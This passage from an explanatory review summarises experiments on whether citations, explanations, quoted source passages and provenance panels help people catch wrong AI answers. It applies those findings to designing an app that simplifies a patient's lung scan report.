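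In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine public issues, such as inflation and vaccine schedules. Adding references raised trust and willingness to share the answer, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree.

People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the answers, so the links prompted some of them to look. But Li and Aral measured trust and did not test whether anyone noticed an error. The rise in trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine issues, which did not include the two health questions.

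In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Some answers had no citations, while others had one or five. For some participants, the citations were web addresses taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

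Participants could see a citation's address by hovering over its number, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. When they looked at a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citation (7.55 against 7.73 out of 10). Reading the address is a very light check, because an address can look relevant even when the page does not support the answer.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

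In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI, which was wrong half the time. Some of the AI's answers had an explanation, some had three links to real web pages, and some had both. The researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves.

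| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. The rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers was statistically clear.

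When the AI was wrong, sources also made people more confident in their own final answers, although most of those answers were wrong too. Explanations made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the AI gave a right answer without sources, 71.4 percent wanted to ask one if there was no explanation, compared with 28.2 percent if there was.

Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how accurate the AI is. If it is right a share *a* of the time and people react in the same way, the percentages of correct decisions would be:

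- with sources only: 73.4*a* + 31.8(1 − *a*)
- with both: 79.9*a* + 23.1(1 − *a*)

If the AI is right less than about 57 percent of the time, people would make more correct decisions with sources alone than with sources and an explanation. Above that, adding the explanation would help because it would lead people to accept more right answers, even though they would also catch fewer wrong ones. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, for example, people would decide correctly 77.1 percent of the time with both and 71.3 percent with sources alone.

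Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent when they had sources but didn't open them. When the AI was right, the figures were 81.7 and 74.8 percent.

Among people who opened a source, 63 percent still accepted the wrong answer. Some may have skimmed the page or missed the relevant line. The researchers had picked the three links at random from a longer list, so some pages may not have answered the question directly. People also chose whether to click, and those who did may already have been more careful, so opening a source may not have caused the 12.8-point difference.

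Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. Still, Kim and colleagues plausibly suggest that software could look for contradictions and highlight them.

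### Passages from the source or an AI's argument

An experiment with AI-filled tables is closer to the lung summary. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 US adults check tables about three articles on wildlife conservation. Each table had five fields, such as "location of the study" and "main finding", and about 30 percent of the entries were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the entry in a keyword search, and the third saw an explanation by a language model.

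The last two rows below are estimates worked out from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30 of every 100 entries were wrong:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per entry | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Entries judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that filled in the table (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
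| Wrong entries caught (of 30) | about 22 | about 24 | about 12 |
| Right entries rejected (of 70) | about 6 | about 11 | about 1 |

The small differences in overall accuracy between the three groups could be due to chance, but the groups made different mistakes. People with AI explanations accepted nearly everything, including most of the wrong entries. People with the three paragraphs caught twice as many errors but also rejected more correct entries, perhaps because the paragraphs did not always contain enough information to confirm them.

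The gap was widest for entries that combined several facts, such as a list of threats to an animal. People judged these more accurately with the full article than with the AI explanation. A short quotation can confirm a place or a date, but readers may need the whole page to check a summary of it.

The experiment's setup made the AI explanations unfairly persuasive. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each entry, but told participants that a different AI would check it. The model still objected to some wrong entries, but most readers probably saw a defence of the entry and mistook it for a check. Explanations that give the case for and against an answer might do less harm. Irons and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking studies in which such explanations reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

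### Explanations for radiologists

Experts may benefit more from an explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or as the top entry in a list of five possibilities.

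Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw little more than the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists spot and correct the model's errors.

Spitzer and colleagues' data do not show that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch wrong diagnoses. The radiologists followed 30.4 percent of wrong diagnoses when they came with faulty step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent when they came with a faulty short explanation. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80 percent of cases against 75), so the radiologists who saw that reasoning received better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit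 from the reasoning.

The step-by-step group still did better in another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was right. If the reasoning helped, it probably did so mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses. They accepted over 90 percent of the correct diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, even when the reasoning contained a mistake.

The list of five did worst. When its top suggestion was wrong, radiologists still adopted it 63 to 80 percent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. A patient reading a list of "possible causes" of a lung spot could make the same mistake.

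### Showing how a number came about

Sometimes the source of a claim is a calculation. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested two ways of showing readers that calculation. Their chatbot made claims about visits to an online shop, such as "67.3% of South African mobile users added items to their cart". One group saw the claims alone, and another saw them next to the computer code behind the numbers. A third saw the claims with citations that opened a panel listing the steps in plain form, such as "filter by country" and the percentage of visitors who reached each page.

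In the second of two experiments, each with 90 people, four of the ten claims were wrong. Participants rated each claim from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate):

| | Claim only | With code | With citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

The chatbot had also marked every wrong claim in red, along with the step that contradicted it, which may explain why the citations appear so successful. Readers of the code had to find the errors themselves, and more than half of them were beginners at programming or had never done any. The result shows that people believe a red mark, but not whether they would find an error in a list of steps without one, or how they would react if the software marked a wrong claim as correct.

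Law and colleagues also measured only how accurate the claims seemed. They acknowledge that someone who spots a wrong claim may not know how to correct it. For the lung summary, a red mark would help most if it came with the right date from the report.

### When is an explanation worth reading?

Much of this evidence fits the argument of Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of working it out themselves and the benefit of being right. In their account, an explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes checking the answer easier than doing the task. If the explanation is as hard to follow as the task is to do, people will accept the answer without checking it.

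Their experiments, which Blanchard and colleagues include in their review, used mazes with a simulated AI. Finding the way out of a large maze takes a while, but tracing a suggested route with a finger takes seconds and shows whether it runs through a wall. An explanation in prose is rarely that easy to check. When a chatbot writes that a spot "has smooth edges, which suggests that it is benign", the patient can easily follow the sentence but would need to read the scan to know whether the edges are smooth.

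Blanchard and colleagues similarly contrast sources, which make an answer easier to check, with explanations, which may only make it feel complete. That feeling of completeness would also explain why people clicked fewer links when Villavicencio and colleagues gave them a diagram of the AI's reasoning. An explanation can make checking easier when readers can test each step themselves, as in arithmetic. In Lim and colleagues' comparison of six layouts, plain steps helped people locate errors.

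Speed alone is a poor measure of the effort of checking. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people spent the least time per entry with the AI explanation, but they caught few errors. Dividing the time by the estimated number of errors caught gives about 210 seconds per error with either the AI explanation or the full article, and 140 with the three paragraphs. These figures are rough because the recorded times cover only entries that people judged correctly, but they suggest that the explanation saved time mostly by leading people to check less thoroughly.

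### Making readers think first

Another approach is to make it harder for readers to accept an answer without thinking. Researchers call features that do this "cognitive forcing functions". An app can ask readers for their own answer before showing the AI's, make them wait for the AI's answer, or show it only on request.

Buçinca and colleagues tested aids like these in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which people made nutrition decisions with an AI that was sometimes wrong. The aids reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others. But people gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chooses designs by user satisfaction would tend to drop the most effective aids.

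Thinking before seeing the AI's answer can also lead to worse decisions. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software whose suggestions made doctors more accurate when they appeared before the doctors had formed a view, but hardly helped afterwards. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, rejecting good advice as well as bad. If the AI is right far more often than the reader, this could cause more errors than it prevents.

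There is less evidence on generated text, and it is less encouraging. In an experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues, listed by Blanchard and colleagues, people wrote data with the help of a language model that sometimes made things up. Aids such as having to formulate an answer first did not always prevent the made-up information from harming their work. Bo and colleagues tried a milder aid, AI advice that implied the answer without stating it, on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. This and two other aids reduced over-reliance, but they generally did not make people better at telling when to rely on the advice.

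Before showing its own date for the next scan, the app could show the patient the radiologist's sentence about follow-up and ask, "According to this sentence, when is your next scan due?" If the two dates differ, the app can send the patient to the clinic. The question takes a few seconds to answer, so the app should reserve it for the one or two entries that could cause harm. Asking patients what they think a lung spot is would be useless, because they usually have no view on it.

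### A quotation beside each claim

The easiest way to let readers check most of the lung summary is to print a sentence from the original report next to the simplified version. The sentence should be visible without a click, since most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a source. Software should copy it from the report so that the model cannot alter it.

| Summary | Radiologist's report | What the patient can check |
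|---|---|---|
| You have a 6-millimetre spot in your right lung. | "6 mm nodule in the right lung." | The size and the side |
| Have a repeat scan in 6 to 12 months. | "Recommend repeat computed tomography in six to twelve months to evaluate interval growth of the pulmonary nodule." | The dates, even without understanding "interval growth" |
| Most spots of this size are harmless. | No matching sentence | That this is general information and not the radiologist's opinion of this spot |

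If the model had written "6 to 12 years" in the second row, the patient could see the mistake at a glance. The empty quotation cell in the third row is useful because without it, a patient could easily assume that the radiologist had called the spot harmless.

A quotation from the report doesn't help patients check a claim if they can't compare the two. If the report mentions "ground glass" and the summary calls it a scar, a patient who knows neither term can't tell whether the summary is right. The app could link such terms to a medical dictionary written by people, which would at least provide evidence from outside the model.

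The quotation may also be genuine but refer to something else. *Beyond fabrication* describes this problem in scientific papers written by AI, where the same number can appear in the records for several different quantities. A report on two spots might recommend a scan in 6 months for one and in 12 months for the other, and a summary could quote the recommendation for the wrong spot. Showing the sentences around the quotation would make this error easier to notice.

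The app can let readers who want more open the quotation to see its paragraph, and then the whole report. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested a similar design, in which a citation opens into an excerpt and then into the sources that the excerpt cites. Participants in a lab study used it to correct AI-generated claims. Their corrections were substantially better than those of people who could only chat with an AI about the papers, and took about the same effort.

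Patients need a different aid to notice omissions, because a finding left out of the summary has no line to put a quotation beside. The app could show the whole report and shade every sentence that the summary quotes. If the summary omitted a swollen lymph node, the sentence about it would be unshaded, and the patient could ask the clinic about it without knowing what it means.
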